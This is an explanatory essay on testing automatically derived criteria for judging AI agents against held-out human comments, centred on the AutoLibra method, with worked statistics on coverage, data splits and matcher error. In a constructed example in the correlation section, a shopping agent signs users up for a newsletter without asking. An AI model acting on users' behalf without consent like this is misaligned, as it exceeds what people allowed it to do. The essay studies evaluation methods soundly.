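# Testing automatically derived evaluation criteria against unseen human comments

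## What is being tested, and why human comments are the yardstick

Automatically derived evaluation criteria are rules for judging an AI system's work that a language model writes after reading people's comments on that work. A second language model can then apply the rules to new work far more cheaply than a panel of human reviewers could. One way to test the rules is to withhold some of the comments from the first model, then count how many of the points in the withheld comments appear in the second model's verdicts. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR first released in 2025, gives the fullest account of this procedure.

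### A complaint about an iPhone

The main example involves a web agent. In this field, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings (here the text of a web page) and choosing an action, such as a click, until it stops. A trajectory is the full record, in order, of what the agent saw and did in one run. In this run, the task was to compare the prices and chips of the iPhone 14 Pro and the iPhone 15 Pro. The agent opened the iPhone tab and clicked on "iPhone 16 Pro Max", which was neither of the requested models. A person who reviewed the trajectory complained that the agent had not used the drop-down menu to choose the 14 or the 15 Pro.

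That comment is about one phone on one page. To make it useful for judging other runs, Zhu and colleagues have a language model tie the complaint to what the agent did and store it as an aspect, which consists of a behaviour, what the person said about it, and a sign (here negative). The model then groups the aspect with similar ones from other runs. Another aspect in the same illustration comes from a search for climbing gear, where the agent searched correctly but did not use the menu that sorts by price. In both cases, the agent missed the right control on the page. The model puts such behaviours into one criterion, "Element Interaction Accuracy", with a short definition (does the agent interact with the correct elements of the page?) and lists of good and bad behaviour. One good example is an agent that correctly uses a search bar to look for news about Brexit.

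The second model, the judge, then applies the criteria. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines this practice broadly as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. Some judges give marks out of ten, some answer yes or no, and some pick the better of two answers. The judge in AutoLibra reads a trajectory and gives each criterion +1, −1 or "not applicable", since a criterion about search terms, for example, has no bearing on a task without a search. Zhu and colleagues rely on the judge's job being easier than the agent's, because the agent had to make a long chain of decisions while the judge only has to classify what happened. Judges still make mistakes, and Gu and colleagues list biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from the same model as the judge. In one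 experiment they cite, with ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B could beat ChatGPT merely because Vicuna's answer was shown second. Those models date from 2023 and much better ones have followed, but a judge's verdicts still need a separate check.

Most evaluations of agents record whether the agent finished its task, which is a simpler approach. The 2025 version of *AutoLibra* calls this goal-oriented evaluation and distinguishes it from behaviour evaluation, which looks at how the agent goes about the task. (This differs from the division between process and outcome, because an evaluator can do either kind at every step or only at the end.) Task success is useful because a program can often verify it, but it is a coarse measure. A success rate counts the iPhone run as a failure, along with a run in which the agent finds the right phones but freezes before answering and one in which it misreads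 the prices, though each needs a different repair. Success can also hide problems, as when an agent clicks a disabled button six times before finding another way to finish. Some complaints do not concern the result at all, such as one quoted by Zhu and colleagues, that an agent has "too much autonomy to decide what to do on its own". They compare success rates to integration tests in software, which check the whole program, and criteria to unit tests, which check one part.

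Experts have written behaviour criteria by hand for several benchmarks, but this takes a lot of annotation and sorting. Pointing out what an agent did wrong is easier, and the people who annotated trajectories for Zhu and colleagues spent less than five minutes on each. When the commenters are the agent's users, their comments also reflect the users' point of view. The commenters were users in only one of the paper's data sets, a collection of runs in which people worked together with an agent. For the web tasks, including the iPhone run, the commenters were five of the paper's authors.

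### Correlation with human scores

Meta-evaluation means evaluating an evaluation method rather than the system it evaluates. Machine translation researchers have done it the longest. In the standard method, as described in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026), researchers score a fixed set of translation systems with both a human protocol and the automatic metric being tested, then measure how well the two rankings agree. The measure of agreement has changed over the years. Researchers first used Pearson's correlation, but Mathur and colleagues showed in 2020 that a few outlying systems can sway it heavily. Pairwise accuracy came next, and it is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. Soft pairwise accuracy, the official measure of the field's 2024 contest, refines this by comparing how confidently the human scores and the metric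 each separate the two systems, so disagreement over a near-tie lowers the result only slightly.

All of these take the same input. For each output there is a human score and a machine score, and the measure turns the whole collection of pairs into one number. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, set this out formally and propose a measure with a different aim, the share of human annotation that a metric can save, but they too compute it from paired scores. Language models as judges get much the same treatment. Gu and colleagues put agreement with human judgments first among the things to check, whether as a plain percentage, as Cohen's kappa (which corrects for agreement by chance) or as a rank correlation. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, still describe comparison with human judgments as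 the typical method. (The "meta-judge" of their title is something else, a language model that reviews another model's verdicts.)

Such a number can be excellent even when the criteria miss something that people keep bringing up. Suppose five people each watch a shopping agent, rate the run from 1 to 10, and write a comment. A judge applies five criteria, all about searching, clicking and answering correctly. Suppose people give two points for each criterion the run satisfies, and take one point off if the agent signed them up for the shop's newsletter without asking, which none of the criteria mention.

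| Run | Criteria satisfied (of 5) | Human rating | Complaint about the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | no |
| B | 2 | 3 | yes |
| C | 3 | 5 | yes |
| D | 4 | 7 | yes |
| E | 5 | 9 | yes |

The Pearson correlation between the second and third columns is 0.99. Pairwise accuracy is perfect, because the criteria put all ten pairs of runs in the same order as people did. By the usual standard these criteria are excellent, yet they cannot capture a complaint that four of the five people have. If the agent signed up the fifth person as well, Run A would drop to 1, the ratings would become 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the correlation would rise to exactly 1. A complaint that everybody makes lowers every rating by the same amount, and subtracting a constant does not change the correlation.

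The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is well known in translation. There the human score is the sum of two parts, adequacy (does the translation convey the meaning?) and fluency (does it read naturally?), and the ranking follows whichever part varies more among the systems that happen to be in the pool. Shayegh and Kazemi express the balance as

β = σ²(a) / (σ²(a) + σ²(f)),

where σ²(a) and σ²(f) are the variances of the adequacy and the fluency scores. When β is close to 1, a metric sensitive to adequacy will do well in the meta-evaluation even if it is poor on fluency. Put the task-related points of the shopping example in place of adequacy and the newsletter deduction in place of fluency, and the variances are 8 and 0.16, which gives a β of 0.98. Shayegh and Kazemi restore the balance by giving some systems more weight than others. That works because the human annotators had already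 marked adequacy and fluency errors separately. Nobody can reweight for a complaint that has no column in the data.

The correlation seems to me right if the purpose is to choose between two agents. The people in the example took off only one point, so the newsletter evidently mattered little to them, and criteria that track their ratings have captured what counts. But someone who wants to improve the agent has to look at the remarks themselves, because four of the five people named a fault that is probably easy to fix, and the criteria will never reveal it. If each of the five comments also contained one remark about the task, and the judge's verdicts matched all of those, the verdicts would match five of the nine remarks.

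### Where the coverage test came from

Researchers sorted remarks in this way before language models existed. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) describes how to find patterns in interviews, broadcasts and other texts. The researcher reads the material, labels features of interest with codes, and sorts the codes into candidate themes. The researcher then checks the themes, first against the extracts filed under each one and then against the whole data set, and splits, merges or discards those that do not hold up. AutoLibra imitates the first part of this process. It ties remarks to behaviours, which corresponds to coding, and groups aspects into criteria, which corresponds to building themes.

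Two of Braun and Clarke's warnings also apply to automatically derived criteria. First, they object to saying that themes "emerge" from data, because this hides the analyst's choices. For derived criteria, those choices are the prompt, the model and the number of criteria requested, and different choices would have produced a different list. Second, they deny that a theme's frequency determines its importance. In Clarke's study of 26 talk shows, the six key themes each appeared in between 2 and 22 of the shows. A tally of matched remarks weights every remark equally, so a report of a dangerous action counts the same as a complaint about slowness. Correlation with ratings is better in this respect, because a rater can give a dangerous run a very low score.

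Language models made it possible to automate the whole sequence. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents LLooM, a system that condenses each text into a few bullet points, clusters the points, and asks a model to propose concepts that connect them. Older topic models return groups of keywords; for a set of hostile social media posts, one produced "women, power, female". LLooM instead returns a concept such as "Dismissal of women's concerns", with a question that a model answers for every text to decide whether the concept applies. LLooM then repeats the process on texts that match no concept, or only concepts so general that they fit at least half the collection. In four trial analyses, its average data coverage, the share of texts that its concepts cover, was 93%, against 77.7% for the topic model.

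A coverage figure already existed in 2024 and was already used to guide the search for better concepts. But it measured how well the concepts covered the texts they came from, and the model scored them by reading those same texts. Zhu and colleagues, who name LLooM as a close model for their own work, also had the trajectory that each comment is about. Their judge applies the criteria to the trajectory, and they compare the result with the comment, which is a person's separate reading of the same run. This is a harder test than asking whether a concept fits a text, because the judge has to identify in the run what the person noticed. Zhu and colleagues then use the result to choose among candidate sets of criteria, which is what they mean when they write that their paper "completes the loop of concept induction".

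Braun and Clarke have since opposed machine analysis in their own field. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) speak for 419 researchers from 32 countries who hold that methods such as reflexive thematic analysis require a human researcher with a standpoint of their own. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares their core concerns but argues that these do not justify rejecting every use of AI, and would rather separate analysis led by an AI from analysis led by a person. The letter from Jowsey and colleagues concerns research whose product is the interpretation itself. Criteria for a web agent have a narrower purpose, and the claim that they match what other commenters say can be checked whether a person or a machine wrote them. The objection still applies to anyone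 who would present a derived list as the one true reading of the comments.

### Two conditions for one match

Zhu and colleagues want to verify at the same time that the criteria cover the behaviours people care about and that the judge applies them accurately. One user in their data praised the AI because it "responds quickly to write and run the Python script". For this remark to count as covered, the list must contain a criterion about prompt responses, and the judge must have given that run a +1 on it. If the criterion is missing, or the judge answered −1 or "not applicable", the remark is uncovered. Coverage is the share of remarks that meet both conditions, and redundancy is the share of the judge's positive and negative verdicts that correspond to no remark.

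Bundling the two conditions makes sense because neither is worth much alone. In the newsletter example, the obvious fix is to complete the list with a criterion about acting only with the user's consent. But a judge that overlooks the pre-ticked box on the checkout page will still answer "not applicable" in all four runs, so the new criterion will not help the people who complained. The disadvantage of bundling is that a low coverage figure does not show which condition failed. A missing criterion calls for a new one, whereas a mistaken verdict calls for a clearer definition or a better judge. Someone has to go through the unmatched remarks one by one to tell the two failures apart.

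## From free comments to criteria and a held-back set

### Who wrote the comments

Whether the criteria cover a comment depends partly on who made it and what they could see. AutoLibra uses comments from two groups who could see very different things about the agent.

The users come from *Collaborative Gym*, an earlier study in which Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) recruited people to work with an agent on one of three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, or analysing a table of data. The person and the agent shared a workspace and a chat panel, and either could act without waiting for the other. In the main experiment, 99 people produced 150 trajectories, so some took part more than once. Zhu and colleagues, who call this data set CoGym, count 197 trajectories with user comments.

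Five of the paper's authors wrote the comments for everything else. They covered 100 trajectories from each of three data sets: Sotopia, where language models play characters in social situations, and the web benchmarks WebArena and WebVoyager. For two text games, Baba-Is-AI and MiniHack, they commented on 18 trajectories in each round of improving the agent. The annotator first sees the task, then steps through what the agent saw and did, and writes a single comment on the whole run. Each run took less than five minutes, so 100 comments took a little over eight hours at most. Annotators cannot mention everything in a single comment, which mainly affects the redundancy figure.

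A user and an annotator will notice different things. The user has to wait while the agent is stuck, but an annotator reads the run afterwards at their own pace and may not notice the pause. The user also knows what they wanted. In the related-work task, where people often had firm views on how to organise the papers, Shao and colleagues measured an average satisfaction of 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for data analysis. An annotator who did not set the task has no such preferences to judge the result against. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they used experts in AI agents as annotators rather than a diverse group, and that they did not study how this expertise affected the criteria.

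### Splitting a comment into aspects

One CoGym user wrote that the agent was "pretty good at giving me a consistent itinerary and vacation plan", but that it "froze on the last couple of minutes". Anyone who wants to match this comment to anything must first split the praise from the complaint, because the whole comment can't be labelled positive or negative, and a judge's verdict on the itinerary has no bearing on the freezing.

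Zhu and colleagues call this step grounding. They give GPT-4o the comment and the full trajectory, and instruct it to break the comment into bullet points and then find the part of the trajectory that each point refers to. They also use constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to a fixed format, in this case an aspect with fields for behaviour, feedback and sign. They spell out the positive aspect of the itinerary comment, and the negative one follows the same pattern.

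| Behaviour | Feedback | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives | The itinerary is consistent | positive |
| The agent stops responding near the end of the session | The agent froze | negative |

The user's comment mentions neither the Maldives nor the 20 days. The model took both from the trajectory, because the behaviour field is meant to record what happened in terms that a reader can check against the run. An aspect is therefore partly the model's interpretation. If the model ties a complaint to the wrong moment, the error carries into every later step. However, human reviewers accepted nearly all of the groundings they sampled.

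On most data sets the model finds one to five aspects per trajectory, with an average of one to two. Coverage is the share of aspects, not comments, that match the criteria, so it depends on how finely the model divides a comment. Suppose the criteria capture the quality of the travel plan but not the freezing. With the two aspects above, coverage of this comment is 50%. If the model had treated "itinerary" and "vacation plan" as separate aspects, two of three would match and coverage would be 67%, even with the same criteria and comment. A person who makes five points in a comment also counts five times as much as a person who makes one.

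### Grouping by behaviour instead of by task

The next step gathers the aspects from all the trajectories used for derivation and sorts them into N criteria. (Zhu and colleagues choose N later, by trying different values.) They first tried a standard statistical method. An embedding model turned each aspect into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together, and the K-means algorithm divided the resulting points into groups. K-means looks for the grouping that minimises

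J = Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Cₖ} ‖x − μₖ‖²,

where Cₖ is the k-th group and μₖ is its average point. In other words, it tries to keep every point near the centre of its own group. The groups that came out mostly followed the tasks and not the behaviours.

Zhu and colleagues report this failure in a footnote but don't explain it. A small example shows a likely reason. Take four aspects: the agent used the wrong menu on a phone site, typed a good search there, and did each of these things on a climbing site. Suppose that in the embedding a change of site moves a point by 3 units, and a change of behaviour moves it by 1 unit at right angles to that. Grouping by site gives J = 1, and grouping by behaviour gives J = 9, so k-means returns a phone group and a climbing group. These groups are useless for evaluation because "things that happened on the phone site" is not a rule anyone can apply to a new run. As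 in the variance problem in translation metrics, the component that varies more decides the outcome.

A language model can follow instructions about which similarities count. Zhu and colleagues told OpenAI's o3-mini to group only very similar behaviours, which keeps criteria narrow, but not to limit a criterion to one website or one character, which would make it too narrow. Praise and complaints about the same behaviour go into the same criterion. The user whose agent froze and the user who praised an agent for quickly running a Python script were both talking about responsiveness, so their aspects belong to one criterion, the first as a bad example and the second as a good one.

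The finished criteria vary in how specific they are. In Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks, one criterion concerns obstacles that cannot move. Its good examples include planning a route around a fixed wall, and its bad examples include pushing against the wall repeatedly. This is narrow enough for two people to agree on most runs, and it applies to any level with a wall. Another criterion from the same game, "Subtask Coordination and Overall Task Planning", is much looser. Several of its good examples describe an agent walking straight to a door, which would fit just as well under "Direct Navigation Efficiency", another criterion on the list. The instruction to group only very similar behaviours evidently did not prevent overlap.

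### What "unseen" should mean

The lists of examples are also the reason for holding comments back. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the bad examples for the criterion about reaching a goal include an agent that kept trying to kick a goblin instead of heading for the stairs. That example comes from a run that somebody commented on. When the judge rates the same run, its prompt already describes what went wrong, so a match with the comment would not be surprising. Testing whether the criteria work elsewhere requires comments that weren't used to write them.

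Zhu and colleagues hold out a random 20% of the trajectories, so a data set of 100 leaves 80 for deriving the criteria and 20 for the test. At one to two aspects per trajectory, the test set contains 20 to 40 aspects, and a single aspect changes coverage by 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

Holding out trajectories is only one way to do it, and each way lets something through.

| What is held back | What can still appear on both sides |
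|---|---|
| Individual comments | The same run, described by another person |
| Whole trajectories | The same tasks and the same commenters |
| Whole tasks | The same commenters |
| All comments by certain people | The same tasks, and the same runs if several people commented on each |
| All comments after a certain date | Returning users and recurring tasks |

Splitting by comment is the weakest option, as a constructed example shows. Suppose fifty people each plan a trip with an agent, and both the user and an observer comment on each run, giving 100 comments. In one run, the agent books a flight that lands at 19:40, although the last ferry to the island leaves at 18:00. The user writes that the flight misses the ferry, and the observer writes that the traveller would have to spend the night at the airport. A random split by comment puts the user's comment in the derivation set and the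 observer's in the held-out set. The model then writes a criterion about transport connections, with "books a flight that lands after the last ferry" as a bad example. The judge matches the run to this example and scores it −1, so the observer's comment counts as covered. But the criterion was derived from the same mistake, so the result doesn't show whether the judge would catch a different one, such as a missed train in Japan.

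This would happen often. If 20 of the 100 comments are held out at random, the other comment on the same run has an 80/99, or 81%, chance of being in the derivation set. Suppose the criteria cover 50% of the aspects on new runs, but 80% on runs with a comment in the derivation set. Splitting by comment then gives an expected coverage of 0.81 × 80% + 0.19 × 50%, or about 74%. Splitting by trajectory gives 50%, and the 24-point difference comes entirely from runs with a comment in the derivation set.

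AutoLibra avoids this leak because it has one comment per trajectory, so splitting by comment is the same as splitting by trajectory. Sotopia is a partial exception. Zhu and colleagues annotate each agent's trajectory in a two-agent conversation separately, so a random split can put one side of the conversation in the derivation set and the other in the test set. A comment that one character gave in too early may describe the same exchange as a comment that the other bargained well. Keeping both sides of a conversation in the same set would fix this and has no downside.

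Splitting by task is stricter, because it can expose mistakes that more runs of the same task would miss. For the MiniHack agent, Zhu and colleagues used the criteria to decide what to improve and then wrote advice into the agent's prompt. The exit was always to the east in the corridor task they worked with, and they told the agent so. This advice failed in other corridor tasks, where the exit can be to the west. The mistake was in the prompt, but a criterion can also depend on a pattern specific to its tasks, for example by listing "moves east" as a good behaviour. In Baba-Is-AI, Zhu and colleagues used 6 of the 40 tasks to derive criteria and held out the other 34. But people commented only on runs of the six, so the held-out tasks test whether the agent improved, not whether the criteria cover what people would have said about its runs there.

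For the data sets that the authors annotated, the commenters worry me more than the tasks would.

There were only five annotators, and a random split leaves the same five people on both sides. Someone who dislikes repeated clicks will complain about them in run after run, and a criterion derived from that person's earlier comments will cover the later ones. Deriving the criteria from four annotators and testing them on the fifth would show how much of the coverage depends on personal habits. Even then, the fifth annotator is a colleague who helped develop the method. The problem is smaller in CoGym, which has 99 participants, though a careful split would still keep each participant's runs together.

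A split by date suits a team that will apply the same list for months while the agent changes. Zhu and colleagues derive more criteria after each round of improvement, since a better agent fails in new ways. In MiniHack, a criterion about fighting giant rats appeared only in the last round. Coverage of later comments will therefore tend to fall even if the original list was good, and the size of the fall indicates how soon the team needs a new one.

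Combining these splits quickly uses up the data. Suppose five annotators each write 20 comments, spread evenly across tasks, and a researcher holds out one annotator and a fifth of the tasks. Only 4 of the 100 comments are by the held-out annotator on a held-out task. The researcher can derive criteria from the 64 comments that involve neither, but has to discard the other 32 because they involve one or the other. With 100 comments, it makes more sense to run the two splits separately and report both figures.

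The people who design the procedure can also leak information between the two sets, however the data are split. Zhu and colleagues chose o3-mini for the grouping step because it gave the best coverage and redundancy. If that comparison used the held-out comments, they were no longer strictly unseen. The instruction not to limit criteria to "one particular website or one particular character" also seems tailored to the web data sets and Sotopia. Tailoring a prompt this way is sensible, but it makes a data set from an unfamiliar field a more convincing test than another 20% of the same data set.

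### How the instructions shape the comments

Zhu and colleagues told their annotators to point to particular things the agent did well or badly, and ruled out general verdicts, such as that an agent solves its task well. This rule helps with grounding, since a general comment refers to no particular part of the run. It probably also makes the test harder, because almost any list of criteria includes one about completing the task, which would easily match general praise.

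But the rule also filters what people say. An annotator who thinks "I would not trust this agent with my credit card" is reacting to the whole run. Under the instructions, the annotator has to turn that reaction into a remark about a specific action or leave it out. If everyone leaves it out, the model will not derive a criterion about trust, and the held-out comments will not show that one is missing.

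The material shown to annotators has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues gave them text without screenshots, even for web tasks, so that people and agents had the same view. The WebVoyager paper had attributed 25% of the failures it analysed to visual grounding, where the agent misreads the screen, but AutoLibra produced no corresponding criterion. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that their method observes only an agent's behaviour. The simpler explanation is that annotators without screenshots had little chance to comment on such errors.

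In CoGym, the influence may have come from a questionnaire. After each session, Shao and colleagues asked users to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the description of every rating mentions how well the agent communicated and how helpful it was. Anyone who wrote a comment with this scale in mind had a reason to bring up communication. But when Shao and colleagues reviewed the trajectories by hand, they found communication failures in 65% of them, more than any other kind of failure, so users would surely have raised the subject anyway.

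No split can correct for any of this, because people wrote the comments on both sides under the same instructions. If a form asked only whether the agent was fast and polite, a list with two criteria could reach nearly full coverage on new tasks, new people and later dates. Collecting some of the held-out comments differently would fix this, for instance with screenshots and a single open question about what the person thought of the run. If coverage is 85% on the usual comments and 60% on these, people wanted to say things that the usual form kept them from saying.

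## When does a criterion count as matching a comment?

The coverage figure also depends on the matcher, the model that determines whether a remark and a verdict are about the same thing. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a web agent had to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa. The judge gave four criteria a +1 or a −1 on this run, and each counts as a trait. The person's comment contained two aspects: a complaint that the recipe had neither chicken breast nor quinoa, and praise for finding a recipe efficiently. The matcher, GPT-4o, linked the complaint to a negative trait about meeting the requirements of the task. It matched the praise to no trait, because the judge had marked the efficiency criterion "not applicable". One of the two aspects has a match, so coverage is 50%. Three of the four traits have none, so redundancy is 75%.

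A complaint can only match a negative trait, because AutoLibra sorts aspects and traits by sign before comparing them. Within each sign, GPT-4o is prompted to choose the best matching trait for each aspect or answer that none matches. This instruction leaves room for interpretation. If a person complains that the agent ignored a menu, and the judge marked the agent down for clicking a wrong button, readers would disagree about whether this is a match.

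### What the human reviewers checked

Zhu and colleagues had human experts review three of the steps that a language model carries out. For each step, they drew 40 random instances from each of five data sets, and the experts marked whether each was completely correct. The figures are the shares marked completely correct.

| Data set | Grounding | Judge | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGym | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
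| Sotopia | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| WebArena | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| WebVoyager | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Baba-Is-AI | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

These are good results for models from 2024 and early 2025, though the paper's margin of ±0.04 applies to the 200 pooled instances of a step, not to a single cell of 40. The steps also run in sequence. If mistakes at each step are independent, the chance that a WebVoyager run gets through all three without a mistake is 0.93 × 1.00 × 0.83, or 77%.

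Matching did worst on WebVoyager, and the paper does not explain why. Overlapping criteria may be part of the reason. The list for WebVoyager includes "Navigation Accuracy", "Step Efficiency & Action Redundancy" and "Error Recovery & Adjustment", and a complaint that the agent kept returning to the same page would fit any of them. A reviewer who would have chosen a different criterion marks the match as wrong, but the complaint counts as covered either way. Mistakes change coverage only when the matcher links an aspect to a trait about something else, which raises coverage, or misses a match, which lowers it.

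The single figure of 0.83 combines all these kinds of mistake, though they affect true coverage very differently. The best coverage on WebVoyager was 88%. Suppose for simplicity that every instance contains one aspect. If all the matcher's mistakes were false matches, true coverage would be about 71%. If they were all wrong choices between overlapping criteria, it would be 88%, and if they were all missed matches, it could be 100%.

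The figures also don't correct for agreement by chance. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger validation that shows how much this can matter. The team had GPT-4 write reviews of research papers and used a second GPT-4 step to match its criticisms with those of human reviewers. Three of the authors labelled 12,035 pairs of criticisms as matching or not, without looking at the pipeline's answers.

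| | Pipeline: match | Pipeline: no match |
|---|---|---|
| People: match | 685 | 95 |
| People: no match | 197 | 11,058 |

The pipeline agreed with people on 97.6% of the pairs, but a program that never reported a match would have agreed on 93.5%, because most pairs of criticisms are unrelated. Precision (77.7% of the reported matches were real) and recall (the pipeline found 87.8% of the real matches) are more informative. Liang and colleagues combine them into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 0.824. In AutoLibra, by contrast, most aspects probably do have a match. If 85% of them do, a matcher that always picked the closest trait would appear about 85% accurate but could not detect a gap in the criteria.

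Agreement also depends on whether reviewers see the model's answer before judging. The reviewers in AutoLibra saw it and said whether they agreed, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to arrive at it independently. Blind labelling produces more disagreement, some of it between people. Liang and colleagues collected three labels for each of 800 pairs, half of which the pipeline had matched, and pairs of annotators agreed 89.8% of the time. A matcher is unlikely to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

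Nobody directly checked how the aspects were grouped into criteria, because Zhu and colleagues considered it too slow for people to sort more than 400 aspects. They treat coverage and redundancy as an indirect check, but this is weak support. The most likely grouping error is to combine unrelated behaviours, which makes a criterion broader, so it fits more comments and can raise coverage. An odd-one-out test would check the grouping more directly. A reviewer would see four aspects from one criterion and one from another, then pick the one that does not belong. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and a reviewer could do forty of these in well under an hour.

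### Correcting coverage for the matcher's mistakes

With separate rates for the two harmful mistakes, anyone can estimate what coverage would have been with a perfect matcher. Call the true coverage c. Let s, the sensitivity, be the share of truly covered aspects for which the matcher reports a match, and let f, the false-match rate, be the share of uncovered aspects for which it reports one anyway. Then

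observed coverage = s·c + f·(1 − c),

and solving for c gives

c = (observed coverage − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An uncovered aspect with a false match corresponds to a healthy person who tests positive.

Suppose 80 of 100 aspects are truly covered, and the matcher has s = 0.95 and f = 0.40. It marks 76 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20 as covered, so observed coverage is 84%. The matcher is right about 88 of the 100 aspects, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.59. With the same matcher, an observed coverage of 85% corresponds to a true coverage of (0.85 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 82%.

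The correction is only three points, even though f = 0.40 is a terrible error rate, because few aspects are uncovered at this level. That leaves few opportunities for a false match, and the missed matches offset some of the false ones. At lower coverage, the same matcher distorts the result much more. An observed 60%, the best figure that Zhu and colleagues report on Sotopia, would correspond to true coverage of 36%. The error rates here are invented, so this is not an estimate for Sotopia, but it shows that a matcher can be good enough for a list that covers nearly everything and still be misleading for a less complete list.

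False matches also shrink the observed differences between lists. Each point of true coverage adds only s − f = 0.55 points to the observed figure, so two lists whose true coverage differs by 10 points will appear 5.5 points apart. Their order stays the same as long as the matcher makes mistakes at the same rates on both. That assumption is doubtful when one list is vaguer than the other, since a vague criterion is easier to match by mistake.

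Measuring f is hard. If about 85% of aspects are covered, a random sample of 60 contains only about nine uncovered ones, too few to estimate an error rate well. A better approach is to sample by the matcher's output, for example 100 matched aspects and 100 unmatched ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 91 of the matches and find a suitable trait for 27 of the unmatched aspects. With an observed coverage of 85%, the corrected figure is 0.85 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.27 = 0.81. This calculation doesn't require s or f, and making 200 short judgments is a modest amount of work.

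A false-match rate for pairs also needs converting to a rate for aspects before it goes into the formula. In the validation by Liang and colleagues, people rejected 11,255 pairs, and the pipeline matched 197 of those, a rate of 1.75%. But each uncovered aspect is compared with several traits, and one false match is enough to count it as covered. If each comparison carries an independent 1.75% risk, an aspect with four candidate traits has a 7% chance of a false match, and one with thirteen has a 20% chance. A longer list can therefore gain coverage just because it allows more false matches.

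### Four ways to decide

AutoLibra's matching is all-or-nothing, as is other researchers' matching of generated criteria to lists written by experts. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts an expert criterion as recalled if at least one generated criterion matches it, and also reports the share of generated criteria that match nothing. These two measures correspond to coverage and redundancy, except that they don't involve a judge's verdict. Yes-or-no matching is easy for people to read and check, but every borderline case has to be counted as either a match or a non-match.

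Graded scores avoid that. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, gives a small language model one expert criterion and one generated criterion, and asks for a similarity score from 0 (unrelated) to 9 (same meaning). Each expert criterion keeps its best score, and recall is the average:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(cᵢ, ĉⱼ),

where c₁ to cₘ are the expert criteria, ĉⱼ are the generated ones, and s is the similarity score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Precision does the same from the other side. The trouble is that the average mixes partial matches with complete ones. Ten expert criteria with a best score of 5 each give a recall of 0.56. So do five exact matches and five criteria with a best score of 1. In the first case the generated list may not say any of what the experts said, and in the second it says half of it.

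A threshold turns the scores back into decisions, but someone has to choose it. Dhole also reports the share of generated criteria whose similarity to every expert criterion falls below a threshold. For criteria that a model wrote without examples, this share was 8.7% at a threshold of 0.1 and 55.7% at 0.2. Reporting only one of these numbers would hide how much the result depends on the threshold.

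In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) study checklists for judging whether an AI agent has reproduced a research paper. They count two criteria as matching if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.7, and deliberately avoid using a language model as the matcher. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) Their method takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and has no prompt for a researcher to adjust until the results look good.

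Embeddings seem a poor choice for comments on agents, though. The iPhone complaint is about a phone and a drop-down menu, while the criterion that covers it is about interacting with the correct elements of a page, so the two texts share almost no vocabulary. Embeddings already failed in AutoLibra's grouping step, where they sorted aspects by task instead of behaviour. The same tendency would make them miss matches between a specific remark and a general rule.

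The remaining option is to show a model the whole list and ask whether it contains the point. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical study by Chen and colleagues that does this with one call for each expert criterion. This method suits comments that span two criteria. If a user complains that the agent "kept clicking a dead button and never told me it was stuck" (an invented example), a criterion about recovering from errors covers half of the complaint and one about communication covers the other half. A matcher that considers one pair at a time may reject both. But a yes for the whole list does not identify which criteria match, so it measures coverage but not redundancy. Asking for the labels of all the matching criteria would measure both.

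### Stricter definitions, lower scores

Skalnes and colleagues show that different matching rules can give substantially different results. They took 105 health questions from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians wrote criteria for judging each answer, and had three models write their own criteria. With the 0-to-9 scores, the F1 between generated and physician criteria was about 0.5. They also tried prompts that explicitly defined a match. One definition counts two criteria as matching if knowing whether an answer meets one is a good guide to whether it meets the other. Another counts them as matching if changing an answer to satisfy one would make it satisfy the other. The strictest requires one criterion to logically imply the other, and with that definition F1 fell to as low as 0.1.

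Part of that drop occurs because the 0-to-9 method gives partial credit and the logical definition doesn't. Even so, the choice of definition affects F1 far more than the quality of the lists does. The largest F1 difference between any two of the three models was 0.04, a tenth of the gap between the definitions. An F1 of 0.5 or a coverage of 85% therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

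Changing the cutoff on a single set of scores has a similar effect. The table shows the share of criteria written by Opus-5, one of the models, that match some physician criterion at each minimum score for a match. Skalnes and colleagues split the criteria by whether an answer from another model satisfied them.

| Minimum score | Criteria the answer satisfied | Criteria the answer failed |
|---|---|---|
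| 1 | 93% | 92% |
| 3 | 69% | 59% |
| 5 | 41% | 30% |
| 7 | 22% | 13% |
| 9 | 3% | 2% |

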